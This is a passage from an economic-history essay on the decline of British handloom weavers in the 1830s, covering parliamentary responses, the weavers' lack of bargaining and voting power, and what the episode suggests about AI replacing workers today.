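By 1834 the weavers had support beyond their own trade. According to Hansard, Bolton sent Parliament a petition with 10,000 signatures, another from its magistrates and clergy, and a third from 45 manufacturers. Parliament set up a committee to question weavers and employers. One weaver, whose testimony Cunningham reproduces, wanted the power loom to be taxed as much as a handloom weaver was, so that "we should have some chance of competing".

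The committee's 1835 report put machinery first among five causes of the weavers' hardship, ahead of taxes, changes to the currency, exports of yarn and competition among employers working for low profits. It recommended local boards to regulate wages. Maxwell asked permission to introduce a bill for this purpose, and the Commons refused by 129 votes to 41.

Opponents of a minimum wage had a serious argument. John Bowring, an MP who had sat on the committee, asked what a starving weaver would do if the legal price were 10 shillings and the only work on offer paid 9. He also argued, probably correctly, that making handwoven cloth more expensive would encourage manufacturers to buy power looms. A minimum wage might have helped in 1808, when factories had few power looms to replace the weavers, but by 1835 it could easily have put many of them out of work.

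Parliament may still have been able to help. William Gillon, who supported the bill, reminded the Commons that it had recently voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies. He offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers, but the government didn't take up the offer. Another supporter counted 800,000 people living by weaving, so the grant would have come to £25 each, nearly two years' pay for someone earning 5s 6d a week.

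John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and MP for Oldham, tried again in December 1837. He described a survey of 876 weaving families in Manchester, who had about a penny-halfpenny per person a day for food and clothes. His motion called for higher wages or lower taxes on necessities, and lost by 73 votes to 11. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, denied that machinery was generally to blame and said there were too many weavers.

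The Commons had already voted for a Royal Commission to investigate. Its inquiries lasted until the early 1840s and led to little help. According to Cunningham, one commissioner thought the weavers' best friends were people who would help them find other work. In a report Cunningham quotes, another commissioner, W. E. Hickson, found that the young were leaving the trade or earning more, while many of the old had waited for better times until they were too frail to do anything else.

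Weavers found it hard to take the commission's advice. An MP complained in 1837 that they applied to the factories in vain while government agents were arranging jobs there for farm labourers. Some weavers also hated the idea of factory work, with its fixed hours and close supervision. But Cunningham cites evidence that by 1840 the air in the factories was often better than in the weavers' rooms.

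### Why the weavers couldn't force a change

Fewer than one man in ten had the vote before 1832. The Reform Act of that year raised the share to about one in five in England and Wales, but new voters generally had to occupy property that a poor weaver couldn't afford. Fielden warned in 1837 that people were demanding a wider franchise because Parliament had refused to help. In 1842 more than 3 million people signed a petition for all men to have the vote, and Parliament refused to consider it.

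A strike wouldn't have helped much by then. If one boy with power looms could do the work of fifteen handloom weavers, about 16,000 boys could have matched the output of all 240,000. Unions had become legal in the 1820s, and even Bowring thought they could raise wages by limiting the supply of labour. But the weavers couldn't limit it, because anyone could learn the trade quickly. They were also scattered across cottages and hamlets, which made a strike hard to organise.

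The weavers paid most of their taxes through the price of goods, so they could withhold those taxes only by giving up the goods. They had little money to spend, so a boycott would have hurt few businesses.

Weavers in India had even less influence. The East India Company governed Bengal, whose people had no say in choosing Parliament. Bowring told the Commons that cheap cloth from English power looms had ruined the muslin weavers of Dacca, in Bengal, and that many had starved. He blamed the machine alone, although British tariffs on Indian cloth had also damaged the trade.

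### What later improved workers' lives

The trade shrank quickly after the 1830s. By 1850 there were 40,000 handloom weavers in cotton, and by 1862 there were only 3,000, compared with 452,000 people working in cotton factories.

Factory workers were in a better position to bargain than handloom weavers. Someone had to mend broken threads and refill shuttles, so a mill full of expensive machines earned nothing if its workers walked out together. Seeing one another every day also made it easier for them to organise. But Acemoglu and Johnson find that factory workers' real wages hardly rose between about 1820 and 1850, so being needed by employers wasn't enough to raise their pay much.

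Acemoglu and Johnson think two later changes improved workers' conditions. Railways, engineering and other growing industries created new kinds of work, including design, repair and clerical jobs, so employers had to compete for workers. Workers also gained political power. Parliament gave the vote to many working men in towns in 1867 and extended it to most men in 1884, and laws in the 1870s gave unions much stronger protection.

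In 1847 Fielden, who had failed to get anything for the handloom weavers, got the Ten Hours Act through Parliament. It limited the working day of women and teenagers in textile mills. These women and teenagers could not vote, but factory workers had campaigned for the law for years, and many landowners supported it partly because they were angry with the mill owners. People without much power can therefore sometimes win when powerful groups disagree.

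Most of the other gains depended at least partly on work that machines couldn't do. Unions could win higher pay because production stopped without their members. The vote depended on such work less clearly, since governments extended it partly because they feared unrest, and people can vote whether or not they have a job. But it would protect people without work only as long as governments had to respect election results.

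### What the weavers' history suggests about AI

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers could repeat the weavers' experience if companies use AI mainly to replace and monitor them. Monitoring helps employers push people harder and gives workers less control over their day. Acemoglu and Johnson think AI could instead give people better information for solving problems and create new tasks for them, and that governments and companies can choose which kind to develop. Workers would still need bargaining power to get a share of the gains.

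This argument is more persuasive about factories than about handloom weaving. Mill owners could have offered shorter hours and cleaner air. It is much harder to imagine an invention that would have let a handloom compete with a machine several times as fast. A society that wanted to protect the weavers would probably have had to pay them directly, as Gillon proposed.

One objection is that the weavers' descendants became far richer than any weaver in 1800, and that Parliament might have delayed that growth or driven the industry abroad if it had stopped the power loom. Economic historians disagree about how long other British workers waited for their wages to rise. One set of price estimates implies that average real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while the estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer imply about 25%.

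Acemoglu and Johnson accept that living standards eventually rose enormously, but a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64 in 1850. The gains also came through new jobs that people could do better than machines. Ricardo wrote in 1821 that if machinery could do all the work people did, there would be "no demand for labor". If AI could learn each new job as quickly as people did, later generations could still be rich, but they would depend on owning property or on state payments, as citizens of some oil states already do.

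American workers are still a long way from that position. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, as Fortune reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count misses people they never hired. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above its trend. Construction workers have some leverage while the building boom lasts, much as the handloom weavers did while the new spinning machines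 were producing more yarn than they could weave.
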